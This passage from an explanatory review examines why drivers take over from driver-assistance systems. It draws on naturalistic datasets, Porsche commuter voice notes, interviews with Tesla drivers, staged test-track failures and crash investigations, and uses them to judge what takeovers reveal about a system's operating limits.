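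Driver use of automation in the Virginia Tech fleet also seems routine. Perez and colleagues found that drivers had a Level 2 feature active for 7.2 minutes of an average 22.8-minute trip, mostly on motorways. They usually overrode it with the brake or accelerator. Steering overrides were rare and probably involved lane changes without a turn signal. Tesla drivers also often change lanes themselves when the car could do it for them. In *Characterizing the use of Tesla's Auto Lane Change Feature in Driver-Initiated Maneuvers* (2022), 19 drivers made 5,154 lane changes, more of them manually than automatically, even though they used Autopilot more than they drove manually. A lane change after a takeover is therefore poor evidence that the system could not have managed it.

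### The ADAS-TO clips

The early studies had few drivers and few car models. For *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) assembled a much broader collection, ADAS-TO (ADAS stands for advanced driver-assistance systems). It contains 16,446 takeover clips from 364 drivers, 2,585 drives and 99 vehicle models.

The researchers achieved this breadth by recording with openpilot, open-source driver-assistance software from comma.ai. In some cars openpilot controls the vehicle, and in others it only records while the factory system is in control. Factory systems account for about two thirds of the clips. The research team recorded some of the drives around Tampa, Florida, and openpilot users contributed the rest. People who install open-source driving software are probably more interested in its limits than the average car owner, so they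 may take over at different moments.

Each clip lasts 20 seconds, with the disengagement in the middle. It combines video of the road with up to 100 measurements per second of the car's motion, the driver's inputs, the lane lines and the vehicle ahead. The published clips contain no video of the driver. To avoid counting momentary changes in the automation's status, Wang and Zhou required the automation to be on for a minimum time before the disengagement and off for a minimum time after it, and they ignored gaps of less than a second.

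Even with such precise data, the start of a takeover is ambiguous. In 65.6% of takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver began to act while the automation was still on. Pressing the brake often switches the system off, so the takeover itself can cause the recorded disengagement. The median delay was only 0.08 seconds, less than two frames of the video. This is too short to matter for most purposes, but an analyst cannot tell from the disengagement time alone whether the driver or the system acted first.

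The large number of car models helps research on ODDs but also complicates it. Wang and Zhou group model years and assistance software versions under one model name, although each version may have its own ODD boundary. A cluster of takeovers across the whole dataset could reflect a weakness that many systems share, or a severe one in a few popular cars.

### What the filter removes

To study how drivers brake and steer in continuous traffic, Wang and Zhou separated planned manoeuvres from other takeovers. Automatic rules first flagged likely turns, lane changes and stops, and reviewers then checked the video and signals.

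| What the clip contains | Clips | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Staying in lane or following traffic | 6,329 | 38% |
| Turning | 4,192 | 25% |
| Stopping for a light, sign or similar control | 3,090 | 19% |
| Changing lanes | 2,581 | 16% |
| Unusual or unclear scene | 254 | 2% |

The main analysis uses 6,206 events from the top row. This choice is sensible for a study of braking, because a driver would slow for a red light whatever the automation did, but it is poor for finding the boundary. Wang and Zhou describe the excluded stops at red lights and stop signs as "beyond the ADAS's capabilities", and many lane-keeping systems cannot turn at a junction either. Together, the turns and stops make up 7,282 clips, more than the analysis retained.

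A red light that the system will not stop for is beyond the system's actual limits, even though drivers meet red lights every day and know what to do. A map drawn from the 6,206 events alone would be most misleading where these limits are best known, because it would show junctions as places where drivers seldom need to intervene.

Not every excluded clip shows a boundary crossing, though. A driver may take over to turn right toward home when the system would have continued safely along the main road. Distinguishing this takeover from one where the system attempted a turn and could not complete it would require knowing where the driver wanted to go and what maneuver the system had planned.

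The filter also removed clips of roundabouts, speed humps and roadworks that shifted the lanes. There are fewer of these clips, but they may be more valuable for a collection of edge cases, since a lane shifted by cones is a good test of a lane-keeping system. The full dataset is public, so other researchers can restore the excluded clips.

They would also have to decide how far to trust the labels. When the team relabelled 325 clips without seeing the earlier labels, the two sets agreed on 79.4% of the clips. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.53. Planned manoeuvres are therefore rather hard to distinguish from responses to traffic.

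### Time-to-collision and looming

Wang and Zhou measure the danger of approaching a vehicle ahead by time-to-collision (TTC), the time until the two vehicles would touch if both kept their present speeds:

TTC = s / c

Here s is the gap between the vehicles and c is the closing speed, or how much faster the rear car is going. With a gap of 30 metres and a closing speed of 5 metres per second, TTC is 6 seconds. If the rear car is no faster, the gap isn't closing and TTC is undefined.

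Looming describes the same situation from the driver's point of view. The image of a car grows as it gets closer, and grows faster when the approach is fast or the gap is short. Wang and Zhou represent looming by Λ = c / s, the inverse of TTC. In the example, Λ is about 0.17 per second, so the gap is shrinking at a rate of about 17% of its length per second.

TTC can keep falling after the driver has started to brake. Its rate of change while the gap is closing is

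dTTC/dt = −1 + s·b / c²

where b is how much more strongly the rear car is slowing than the one ahead. TTC starts to rise only when b exceeds c²/s, or 0.83 metres per second squared in the example. But any steady value above half of that is enough to prevent a collision. A driver who brakes at 0.6 metres per second squared behind a car at constant speed will therefore avoid it, although TTC falls at first.

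This matters for one of the study's main results. In 2,031 events, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation disengaged. In 78.5% of them, the minimum TTC was lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. Among takeovers that involved braking, average TTC reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after disengagement. Drivers intervene while a gap is closing and brakes need time to take effect, so the lowest value usually comes afterwards. This explains the result more simply than the idea that taking over increased the danger. The result is a good reason to keep collision-avoidance systems ready during a takeover, but it is not evidence that the automation would have done better.

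### The safety-critical cases

Wang and Zhou also reviewed 749 takeovers that looked dangerous in the data. They selected these from 5,781 events at more than 3 metres per second, using nine warning signs. These signs included a time to collision below 2 seconds, braking harder than 5 metres per second squared and a car more than 0.85 metres from the centre of its lane. Reviewers then labelled what they saw, often giving one case several labels.

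| Label | Cases | Share of 749 |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid closing on a vehicle ahead | 323 | 43% |
| Rapid closing in which video and recorded lead vehicle disagree | 97 | 13% |
| Sharp curve | 122 | 16% |
| Large or very close vehicle nearby | 107 | 14% |
| Sudden cut-in by another vehicle | 82 | 11% |
| Merging, splitting or changing lanes on the road ahead | 69 | 9% |
| Lane lines hard to see | 58 | 8% |

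This table provides many examples for a catalogue of edge cases. Its percentages are less useful because they depend partly on the warning signs used to select the cases. Selecting for low TTC, for example, raises the share of cases with rapid closing. Most of the signs also describe the seconds after the disengagement, when the driver was already in control. A case could therefore have been included because a nervous driver braked hard for a shadow, even though the automation was doing nothing wrong.

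In the 97 cases of disagreement, all among the 323 rapid closings, a vehicle was visible in the car's path, but the recorded data omitted it, registered it late or described it inconsistently. The recordings do not establish that these were perception failures, a functional insufficiency of the kind that ISO 21448 describes, because a factory system may have tracked the vehicle correctly without sharing this with the recorder. Wang and Zhou do not attribute the disagreement to any particular sensor or controller.

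One recording of a car rapidly closing on the vehicle ahead is still informative. The factory system barely changed the car's speed for much of the approach and began slowing it late, and then the driver braked sharply. Wang and Zhou gave the same traffic data to two standard models of how drivers follow other cars, and both started braking earlier. An engineer could reproduce this approach in a test and let the automation finish it without the driver intervening.

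### Closing episodes with and without a takeover

Studying takeovers alone cannot show what prompts them, because similar situations may occur without a takeover. Wang and Zhou therefore looked at episodes in which a car closed on another vehicle and the driver took over, and compared them with episodes from the same drives in which the automation stayed on. They wanted to test whether drivers intervene when the car closes in faster than a human driver would allow.

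This required a model of human braking. They fitted one to 822 takeovers after which the driver followed the same vehicle for at least five seconds. Leaving out a delay of about a third of a second, the fitted rule is

braking = 3.21 · v^0.74 · s^−0.22 · Λ

with speed v in metres per second and the gap s in metres. Doubling the looming doubles the braking, and a higher speed or a shorter gap also increases it. A car travelling at 25 metres per second with the earlier gap of 30 metres and looming of 0.17 would brake at about 2.7 metres per second squared. When Wang and Zhou tested the rule on drivers they had not used for fitting, its typical error in the gap over five seconds was 1.34 metres, given the actual motion of the vehicle ahead.

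They then applied the rule to the period before the takeover. For each moment, they started from the car's real state one second earlier and calculated where a driver following the rule would be now. Excess looming is the amount by which the real looming exceeds the calculated value, or zero if it doesn't:

D = max(0, Λ_real − Λ_model)

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second, 50 metres behind another vehicle and closing at 2 metres per second. If it does not slow down, its looming after one second is about 0.042 per second. The modelled driver would have reduced the closing speed to roughly 1.65 metres per second by then, giving a looming of 0.034. The excess of about 0.007 is small, but it was above the median in the data.

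The main comparison covered 1,887 episodes with no driver input in the three seconds before the gap began to close. In 308 of them, the automation disengaged within the next three seconds. Each additional 0.01 per second of excess looming raised the odds of disengagement in the next quarter-second by about 20%, after adjusting for speed, closing speed and looming itself. The average chance of disengagement in any quarter-second was about 1.8%, so an additional 0.01 per second would raise it to about 2.2%.

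In Wang and Zhou's study, adding excess looming improved prediction modestly, raising the AUROC from 0.756 to 0.765. AUROC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen moment just before a disengagement than to one that no disengagement followed. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Two other rules of human driving produced similar gains, and a flexible machine-learning model that used the car's recent motion did about as well without any such rule.

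When set to raise a false alarm in about 5% of the episodes without a takeover, the model detected 48% of the disengagements, and 29% at least a second in advance. That is too unreliable for a warning system, and nobody can convert the 5% into false alarms per hour without recordings of all the driving between the episodes. Predicting takeovers has since become a separate task, with a benchmark called BATON.

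An earlier prediction study, *Modeling Driver-Automation Interaction using A Naturalistic Multimodal Driving Dataset* (2022), used 98 trips by two drivers and found that even small steering movements and speed changes led to Autopilot disengagements. But a small steering movement may mean the driver has already started to take over, in which case the model is partly detecting a takeover that has begun. Wang and Zhou reduced this problem by leaving driver inputs out of their predictors, though early braking could still affect the car's measured speed.

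Excess looming suggests that some drivers take over when the car brakes later than they would, which fits the cautious takeovers described in the first section. A system that brakes late might still brake in time, so drivers can take over while it is well within its actual limits.

### The driver's reason and the road not taken

Recordings are the best evidence of where and when ordinary drivers intervene and how hard they brake or steer. If researchers also keep the uneventful driving, recordings can show whether drivers intervene more often in some conditions than in others. Yang and colleagues found that the road was curved before 61% of normal Autopilot takeovers. This would suggest a problem with curves only if curves made up much less than 61% of the driving with Autopilot on. ADAS-TO consists of clips around takeovers, so researchers cannot use it to compare takeover rates across conditions.

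Even a perfect recording doesn't show why the driver took over. Of the 308 disengagements in the main comparison, 209 began with the brake, and 12 involved no recorded pedal or steering input. In those 12 cases, the driver may have pressed a cancel button or the system may have switched itself off. Video of the driver's face would show whether they were looking at the road, but not whether they were worried, bored or about to leave at the next exit. A study at Porsche collected voice notes from drivers to learn their reasons.

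The takeover also ends the automation's attempt to deal with the situation, so the recording does not show what the system would have done next. The human-braking rule does not provide this information, because it estimates what a person would have done in the preceding second. Waymo can estimate its system's next actions by running its own software in a simulation. Outsiders could in principle try the same for the third of ADAS-TO clips in which openpilot was driving, since its code is public, but they would have to simulate how the camera's view changed once the car left its recorded path. For the factory systems in the other two thirds, they would need the manufacturer's software.

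## Drivers' own reasons for taking over

Recordings do not show why a driver took over, so researchers have asked drivers in two ways. Some have drivers record a voice note right after each intervention, which ties the reason to a specific time and place. Others interview drivers about months or years of experience. Interviews cover many more situations, but the researchers usually have no recording to check the answers against.

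### Voice notes from Porsche commuters

Schwager, Grimm and colleagues (2024), in *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving*, had Porsche employees commute in a test car for a week and explain every intervention. Of the 26 participants, 17 provided usable data. All of them already knew the feature and drove their usual route, because people in pilot tests had been more cautious with an unfamiliar system or road. After each intervention, they handed control back to the car and recorded themselves on a smartphone saying what they had done, in what situation, why, and what they had wanted the car to do instead.

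The feature was a Level 1 function that controls speed while the driver steers. It follows the legal limit, slows for curves, turns and roundabouts, and keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead. All other interaction with traffic lies outside its operational design domain (ODD). The driver has to recognise, without a takeover request, when to brake for red lights and give way to crossing traffic.

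The 17 drivers covered 4,334 km in about 93 hours and produced 3,335 annotations, or one every 1.7 minutes. Drivers with long commutes would dominate a simple count, so Schwager and colleagues calculated percentages for each driver and then averaged them across drivers.

| Reason for the intervention | Share, averaged over drivers | Inside the ODD? |
|---|---|---|
| Preference: speed on a straight road | 26% | Yes |
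| Preference: speed at a curve, turn or roundabout | 14% | Yes |
| Preference: when to speed up or slow down for a new limit | 10% | Yes |
| Preference: other | 4% | Yes |
| Wrong input data: vehicle ahead | 7% | Yes |
| Wrong input data: speed limit or map | 5% | Yes |
| System limitation: traffic the function does not handle | 28% | No |
| Accidental, unknown or other | 6% | Unclear |

In total, preference accounted for 53.7% of interventions, system limitations for 27.7% and wrong input data for 12.3%.

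Some of these interventions were not takeovers. A driver who raises the set speed with a lever leaves the automation in control, and such lever changes made up about 73% of the speed adjustments on straight roads. In 11% of the traffic interactions, drivers were switching the function back on after a long stop. If these proportions also hold for the averaged shares, excluding both groups would lower preference from a majority to about 45%, still the largest share, and raise wrong input data to about 16%.

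The instructions probably affected the mix of reasons too. Drivers had to use the function as much as possible, so they may have kept it on in places where they would normally have switched it off, such as a street with many traffic lights. When a voice note was missing or incomplete, the researchers still assigned a reason if it seemed obvious from the vehicle data, so part of the table relies on the kind of guesswork that voice notes were supposed to replace.

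### What the reasons reveal about the ODD

Preference and wrong input data together account for the 66% of interventions that occurred inside the ODD, but have very different implications for the boundary. Errors in detecting other vehicles point to functional insufficiencies, unless a component was faulty. In 47% of the errors concerning the vehicle ahead, the function had not detected the vehicle. In another 24%, it kept responding to a vehicle that had turned off or changed lanes, and in 22% it responded to the wrong object, such as a car parked at the roadside. Missing a vehicle is more dangerous than braking for a parked car, which is mostly a nuisance, but both errors would be worth including in a collection of edge cases.

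The traffic interactions mainly confirm the declared boundary. Nearly half were braking in give-way situations and a quarter were braking at red lights, which Porsche already knew the function ignores. The notes also show how often an ordinary commute crosses that boundary, with 802 traffic interactions, or about one every 5 km.

On open roads, drivers mostly corrected things they disliked, but behind another vehicle they reported 207 errors in detecting the vehicle ahead and only 45 cases in which they disliked how the Porsche function followed it. In the recordings that Wang and Zhou analysed, drivers tended to take over when the car closed in faster than a human driver would allow. The Porsche results suggest that differences in braking style may not explain all such takeovers, since sensing errors were the more common complaint there. The comparison is slightly biased towards sensing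 errors, because drivers could also choose a longer or shorter following distance in the settings, and the study did not count those changes.

After the week, the drivers rated their satisfaction with the function. Schwager and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between these ratings and the number of interventions per minute. A value of −1 would mean that drivers who intervened more were always less satisfied, and 0 would mean there was no such pattern. The correlation was −0.53 for interventions inside the ODD (p = 0.03) and −0.32 for those outside it (p = 0.22), and only the first was statistically significant. The researchers suggest that drivers may be more lenient about situations the function was not designed to handle.

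That is plausible, but 17 drivers are too few to establish it. In a group this small, a correlation of −0.32 is compatible with a true value from about −0.7 to +0.2, which includes −0.53. The data support a link between dissatisfaction and interventions inside the ODD, but they do not show that interventions outside it matter less. The causal direction is also uncertain, since people who dislike a feature may be quicker to override it.

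### Preference as a confounder

Drivers' preferences confound research on the ODD boundary because they are a separate cause of takeovers and can produce patterns that look like technical limits. Many of the preferences in the Porsche study were for speeding. About 85% of the speed adjustments on straight roads took the car above the legal limit, which the function obeys by design. An analyst who saw only the pedal and lever data might conclude that the function had trouble choosing a speed.

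Preferences also varied widely between drivers. Two of the 17 never raised the set speed above the limit. Six drivers accounted for more than 80% of the cases where a driver wanted to slow down later for a lower limit. The function's apparent problem at speed limit signs nearly disappears when those six are excluded.

Takeovers can cluster in one place because of a driver's preference, even where the function has not reached a limit. In *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026) analyse the commuting data further and report that individual drivers intervened consistently in a few particular curves but not in similar ones. Ten takeovers in the same curve could therefore come from one person who likes to take it faster. Takeovers by ten different people are better evidence of a limit, though people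 can also share a preference.

The 2026 study then tested a speed function that learns from the driver's interventions. In a simulator, 43 regular users of driver assistance drove a 4.5 km rural road, first with the ordinary function and then with the learning one. The learning function roughly averages its planned speed with the driver's, so if it planned 50 km/h at some point and the driver went 60, the new plan is about 55. Because people react late, the algorithm extends each pedal correction back along the road by up to three seconds of driving before averaging.

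The share of driving time with an intervention in effect fell from 55% with the ordinary version to 23% with the adaptive one. Everyone drove the ordinary version first, so practice may explain some of the drop. But the simulated route contained no situations outside the ODD, and the adaptive version was no better at detecting anything. A manufacturer can therefore reduce takeovers without extending the ODD, which is a good reason to distrust a falling takeover rate as a measure of technical progress.

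On a map of takeovers, whatever bothered the driver may lie well before the point where the recording shows a pedal press, because a car at 100 km/h covers 83 metres in three seconds.

### Interviews with 103 Tesla drivers

Nordhoff and De Winter interviewed 103 people about two Level 2 systems that do much more than control speed. Tesla's Autopilot was mainly for motorways, while Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta also drove on city streets. Of the interviewees, 82% had used both. They spoke over Zoom and could see the list of questions. The analysis uses their answers to two of these: whether and why they disengage the systems, and when the systems disengage themselves.

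Nordhoff then coded the transcripts, labelling each relevant passage. The initial labels were the causes that Boggs and colleagues had used for California's test fleets, such as perception and planning. Nordhoff added a category when a passage fitted none of these, and kept only categories that came up at least five times. Nordhoff did all the coding, so there is no measure of whether a second reader would have chosen the same labels.

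The resulting model includes the driver, the automation and other people. Drivers take over if they doubt that the automation can handle what is coming. The automation monitors the driver and switches itself off if, for example, it detects too little attention. Passengers and other road users matter because drivers take over to spare them discomfort or avoid angering them. Nordhoff and De Winter treat the driver and the automation as equivalent agents, which seems to overstate what a steering-wheel sensor can do. Still, the model is a useful reminder that the system may disengage for reasons unrelated to the road. Several drivers lost Autopilot because they exceeded its maximum speed while overtaking a lorry.

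Some categories are much more likely than others to indicate a limit of the system. In the table below, an unprotected turn is a turn across oncoming traffic that has the right of way.

| Category | What drivers described | Likely boundary signal? |
|---|---|---|
| Bad weather | Snow or water covers the cameras and the system hands over | Yes |
| Missing lane markings | The car centres itself in what it takes for one very wide lane | Yes |
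| Construction and other obstacles | The car does not detect them or steer around them | Yes |
| Unprotected turns | The car creeps forward while traffic is approaching | Yes |
| Haste | The driver is late and the system is too cautious | No |
| Enjoyment | The driver wants to drive a mountain road | No |
| Embarrassment | The car does something odd in front of other people | Usually not |
| Passenger discomfort | A spouse refuses to ride with the system on | Usually not |

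The last two rows are less clear-cut than they look. One driver switched off FSD Beta near a woman with a dog, expecting the car to miss them but make a foolish-looking turn. The driver acted out of embarrassment, but the turn might still have been worth an engineer's attention. Another driver's wife threatened divorce if the system was turned on again with her in the car, after what the driver counted as three near-accidents. Conversely, someone who takes over in light rain may only be nervous.

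The anticipated-failure category includes cautious takeovers, and some of these drivers admitted the car might have handled the situation. One driver braked for slowing traffic about 80% of the time despite being "pretty sure it would stop". Another took over in corners the car could probably have managed safely, because its driving style differed from their own.

One driver, by contrast, let FSD Beta approach a stop sign at 45 miles per hour to see what it would do. The car ran the sign and stopped on the far side. This one decision not to intervene is better evidence of a limit than many cautious takeovers, but the method isn't one to recommend on public roads.

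### Enthusiasts, memory and missing counts

Nordhoff and De Winter recruited their interviewees on Reddit, Discord, Tesla Motors Club and similar forums; 91% were men and 30% were engineers. Some of them drove the same stretch of road after every software update to see whether the car had improved. Their takeovers, like those of people who experiment with borrowed cars, are a poor guide to takeovers on ordinary commutes. Forum members also read each other's accounts, so ten people who describe the same fault in the same words may not have noticed it independently.

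Another weakness is that the interviews relied on memory. The researchers asked about disengagements in general, and a near-miss with a train is easier to remember than many routine takeovers at a motorway exit. Drivers can also be wrong about causes. Several linked sudden braking to Tesla's decision to stop using radar. They may have been right, but the researchers did not check the interviewees' explanations against vehicle data.

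The first version of the study gave no frequencies. The journal version, *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* (Nordhoff, 2024), lists a number beside each of its 35 subcategories. A program produced these numbers by searching the transcripts and counting each time a word indicating the reason appeared within ten words of a word indicating disengagement, so they are not counts of drivers or takeovers. It found 149 matches for objects and events, 75 for weather and 2 for embarrassment.

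Nordhoff included a subcategory only if at least five interviewees mentioned it, so the program missed most mentions of embarrassment when it counted only 2. It may also have overcounted other subcategories. "Other turning situations" had the most matches, 186, perhaps partly because people talk about "turning off" the system. The counts cannot show that turns cause more takeovers than bad weather does.

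Interviews are better than recordings at revealing where drivers avoid using a feature. One interviewee always switched Autopilot off before a particular motorway corner where the map was wrong, then switched it back on afterwards. In the vehicle data, this would look like a routine takeover. Others never used FSD Beta in heavy traffic, so no takeover could occur there, and a map of takeovers would make those roads look unproblematic.

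The loss of attention that MIT researchers recorded with Autopilot also came up in the interviews. *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta* (Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues, 2023), which analyses the same 103 interviews, reports that drivers became complacent about Autopilot over time. Some slept while driving or hung weights on the steering wheel to simulate their hands. FSD Beta needed constant supervision, so a difference in takeovers between the two systems could partly reflect how closely drivers were watching.

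### Newer software and newer reports

The software these drivers described has changed a great deal. Tesla now calls it FSD (Supervised), and it is built around a neural network that learned to drive from human examples. One North American interviewee said that FSD Beta almost always came to a complete stop at roundabouts. In *Article 39*, its evidence for approval in Europe, Tesla reports that the current system passed 98.9% of 6,974 roundabout tests in six European cities, with no safety-critical events. The roads and drivers were different, so comparing the two accounts does not show how much the system has improved, but the old complaints no longer describe it well.

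Emergency vehicles are a similar case. One interviewee complained that the car slowed far too aggressively for distant flashing lights. S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Tesla rolls out FSD v14.3 update with MLIR rewrite* reports that a 2026 release refined how the system responds to such vehicles. The interview categories are still useful as a list of situations to test, but not as a description of the system's current limits.

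More recent interviews have the same problem on a smaller scale. In *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera (2026) interviewed 17 FSD users between March and July 2024, after Tesla had dropped the Beta label. They stopped recruiting partly because further updates would have left participants describing different software. One participant described having to rebuild trust after every update and relearn what the car could and could not do.

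Another participant had driven through certain junctions "a hundred times" and estimated that the car behaved the same way on 98 of those drives, then did something else without warning. The figures are rough, but if the description is right, the actual boundary at such a junction is probabilistic, and a single takeover or smooth passage reveals little about it. The driver also can't learn the boundary the usual way, by noticing where the car fails and being careful there.

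Tesla now asks drivers for a reason after every takeover. Electrek's *Tesla now forces drivers to give feedback when intervening on ‘Full Self-Driving’* reports that an update in late April 2026 added an on-screen prompt, which stays until the driver chooses "Preference", "Discomfort", "Navigation" or "Critical", or records a voice note. FSD has nearly half a million subscribers, so this is the Porsche design on a very large scale.

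The answers are probably much less reliable, though. Electrek reports that some drivers tap any option to clear the screen, and that an empty voice note clears it even faster. Tesla also replaced "Other" with "Navigation" soon after introducing the options, so counts from before and after are hard to compare.

Even honest answers would provide little information about the ODD, because there is no option for weather, roadworks or missing lane lines. "Critical" describes how urgent the takeover felt, so a driver could choose it for a real failure or for a situation the car was about to resolve. The "Preference" option is more useful, because analysts could use it to filter out many irrelevant takeovers before looking for edge cases. But if a driver pressed it out of habit after a serious error, this filter would also remove that takeover.

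### One roundabout, several reasons

The driver's reason for taking over matters. For example, if a recording shows a car slowing as it approaches a roundabout and the driver pressing the accelerator, an analyst might reasonably suspect that the system had braked unnecessarily.

The usual explanation for takeovers in the Porsche study was impatience. Of the preference interventions at curves, turns and roundabouts, 32% were requests for more speed at a roundabout and 3.5% were requests for less. The function was slowing down as its designers intended. But the Tesla driver who complained of complete stops at roundabouts also pressed the accelerator, because the car had stopped and someone was waiting behind. In that case the system had failed to make progress, which is a shortcoming even if it endangers nobody.

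The brake pedal is just as ambiguous.

| Pedal | Driver's reason | Meaning for the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator | The Porsche function is slower than the driver likes | None |
| Accelerator | FSD Beta has stopped and a car is waiting behind | The system does not handle the entry well |
| Brake | Another car has the right of way, and the Porsche function does not give way | The car has left the declared ODD |
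| Brake | The driver would like a gentler approach | None |

Video would often separate the two braking cases by showing the other car, but it would help less if the driver braked before that car came into view. An interview could reveal that roundabouts are a problem, as it did for FSD Beta, but "I take over at roundabouts" fits all four rows. The Porsche notes can separate them because Schwager and colleagues also asked what the driver had wanted the car to do instead. The answer shows whether the driver is describing a preference ("go faster") or a limit ("let the other car through").

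## Boundary crossings in which no driver takes over

Every takeover described so far began when the driver acted, but in a missed takeover the driver acts too late or not at all. If a collection includes only successful takeovers, a stretch of road where the driver missed one looks the same as a stretch the system handled well.

Drivers fail to take over because they don't notice the problem, expect the car to deal with it, or react too slowly. A driverless car has nobody to take over. If missed takeovers occurred at random, they would only make the collection of recorded takeovers smaller. But drivers probably pay least attention where a system usually does well, so the rare failures of a good system are the most likely to go unrecorded.

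### Failures staged on a test track

Researchers can cause a failure themselves to find out how often drivers miss it. Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin (2021), in *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance*, tested 96 drivers in an Infiniti Q50 with adaptive cruise control and modified steering automation. In training, they told some drivers that the steering was highly capable and others that it might work poorly in curves. They varied the real capability separately, so some drivers expected more than the car could do and others expected less.

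Each participant drove 36 miles on public roads and then went up and down a test track at 40 miles per hour, sometimes texting or watching a video when asked. On the seventh of twelve runs, each participant faced one of two hazards without warning. For some, a safety driver in the back seat used a concealed second steering wheel to steer the car across the right-hand lane line. For the others, the vehicle directly ahead swerved away, revealing another that had braked from 40 to 20 miles per hour.

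Thirteen of the 96 drivers (14%) had not reacted when the experimenter intervened six seconds later. At 40 miles per hour, a car covers more than 100 metres in that time.

Not all of these were missed takeovers. Most of the drivers who did not react in the usual way were watching the road, and many already had their hands on the wheel. Several left the braking to the cruise control when the slow vehicle appeared, and said afterwards that they had wanted to "see what the car would do". The factory cruise control could slow the car, so that situation was still within the system's actual boundary. The lane departure is a clearer test because the automation was not going to correct it.

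Victor and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, found a more worrying version of the same behaviour. Participants drove on a test track with supervised automation that worked almost perfectly for about half an hour. The car then failed to respond to a stationary car or a large bag in its path. Of the 76 drivers, 21 (28%) crashed into the obstacle while looking at it.

Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but neither the reminders nor explicit instructions about the system's limits prevented the crashes. The drivers saw the obstacle but apparently did not realise that they had to act. A driver-monitoring camera would have recorded them as attentive, so the fact that an attentive driver does not take over is weaker evidence than it seems that the system can handle the situation.

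The two percentages do not show that either system was safer to supervise. One is based on crashes and the other on people who had not reacted within six seconds. Also, in one of the events staged by Russell and colleagues, the car could brake by itself.

Drivers' expectations affected how they prepared for trouble more clearly than how they responded to it. On the test track, drivers who had heard that the steering was highly capable were about three times as likely to have their hands off the wheel just before the surprise event. Training had no statistically significant effect on how quickly the events ended.

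Experiencing a failure also changed how people supervised the car. Afterward, the odds that a driver's hands were off the wheel for most of a sampled period fell by about half, and drivers looked at the road more, even though the experimenters had told them that no more surprises were planned. Their stated trust in the steering did not fall significantly. Drivers may therefore take over more often after a failure, even on the same road with the same software, and an analyst could mistake this for a decline in the system's performance.

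### What staging and warnings do to realism

The experiment measures how reliably drivers detect a failure once it happens. It doesn't show where a real system would drift out of its lane, because a human produced the lane departure by turning a hidden wheel. An analyst using the result to estimate how many boundary crossings go unrecorded would have to assume that drivers on ordinary roads miss them at a similar rate.

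That is a strong assumption, and it could be wrong in either direction. The researchers asked people to text and watch videos, which many drivers would not do on a public road, and they intended to show a potential worst case. But the participants were in an unfamiliar car with an experimenter present, and they encountered the failure within a single four-hour session. An owner might encounter the first serious failure after a year of uneventful commuting, when they expect it much less.

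Participants may also assume that a university would not let them crash, which would make them more willing to wait and see what the car does than they would be in traffic. However, the Tesla driver who let a car run a stop sign had no such protection.

Experiments with takeover requests can test only those boundary crossings that the system detects. If a car has not recognised a row of cones, it will not request a takeover because of them. Russell and colleagues review several simulator studies that used takeover requests. In one, by Gold and colleagues, participants learned about the system's limits beforehand and received a request seven seconds before an imminent crash. In another, by Banks and Stanton, nearly a quarter of drivers failed to regain control after a request, possibly because the display left them unsure whether the automation was on.

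Takeover requests are also easier to handle when they come at regular intervals. Merat and colleagues found that drivers performed better when the automation switched off every six minutes than when it switched off because they had looked away from the road. Attention may explain part of this difference, since every driver in the second condition had been looking elsewhere. Real roadworks do not occur at regular intervals, so results from a fixed schedule are likely to be too favourable.

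Early simulator studies of unannounced failures produced worse results than most of these. According to a 1998 review by Stanton and Young, 40% of drivers could not intervene in time to avoid a crash when adaptive cruise control failed. Those systems were simple by current standards, so the figure should not be used as an estimate for modern cars. It does suggest that the problem predates current driving automation.

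### Drivers who mistake what the car is doing

Some drivers miss a takeover because they are wrong about which system is active or what it can do. Researchers call this mode confusion, a term from aviation, where a pilot might believe the autopilot is holding altitude after it has changed to another mode. The Dutch research organisation TNO examined the problem for a government considering whether to include human factors in vehicle approval. Its report, *Application of SOTIF for the assessment of HMIs* (van der Ploeg, Subraveti and colleagues, 2025), defines mode confusion as a mismatch between a user's mental model of a system and reality.

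They identify three causes. A driver may misread the car's behaviour, for example by thinking that cruise control is slowing for traffic when the car is losing speed on a hill. A driver may also misunderstand the system, for example by not knowing that heavy rain impairs its sensors. Finally, a driver may roughly understand the system but underestimate the danger, for example by looking away from the road just before a complicated merge.

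In the rain example, the driver misunderstands the operational design domain (ODD). A driver who believes that the ODD includes rain has no reason to take over when rain starts, so the record contains uneventful automated driving in rain until the failure.

Confusion in the other direction, when a driver thinks the steering automation is on but it has switched off, is even harder to find. The car is already under manual control when it drifts out of its lane, so a search for takeovers finds at most an earlier disengagement. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) found evidence of something similar in an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot that it closed in April 2024. It identified 111 crashes in which a car left the road after the driver had inadvertently switched off the automated steering.

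It is hard to tell how often mode confusion causes a missed takeover. Slow reactions may be a sign of it, but van der Ploeg and colleagues point out that they may also come from fatigue or inattention. Questionnaires can test what drivers believe about a system, but the answers depend on how drivers interpret the questions. The researchers conclude that no single method fully captures the problem.

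### Crashes outside the intended conditions

Crash investigations, unlike staged failures, show a real system failing with an ordinary driver. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates major US transport accidents, described a clear case in its 2020 report on a fatal crash in Delray Beach, Florida. A Tesla Model 3 on Autopilot struck a lorry crossing the highway. The driver had switched on the automated steering about ten seconds earlier, and neither the driver nor the car braked or steered to avoid the lorry.

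The car was outside Autopilot's declared boundary because the highway had side entrances and crossing traffic, for which Tesla had not designed the system. The crash showed that the car was also outside the system's actual boundary. The NTSB attributed the crash to the lorry driver's failure to give way and the Tesla driver's inattention due to overreliance on automation. It listed Tesla's failure to limit Autopilot to its intended conditions as a contributing factor.

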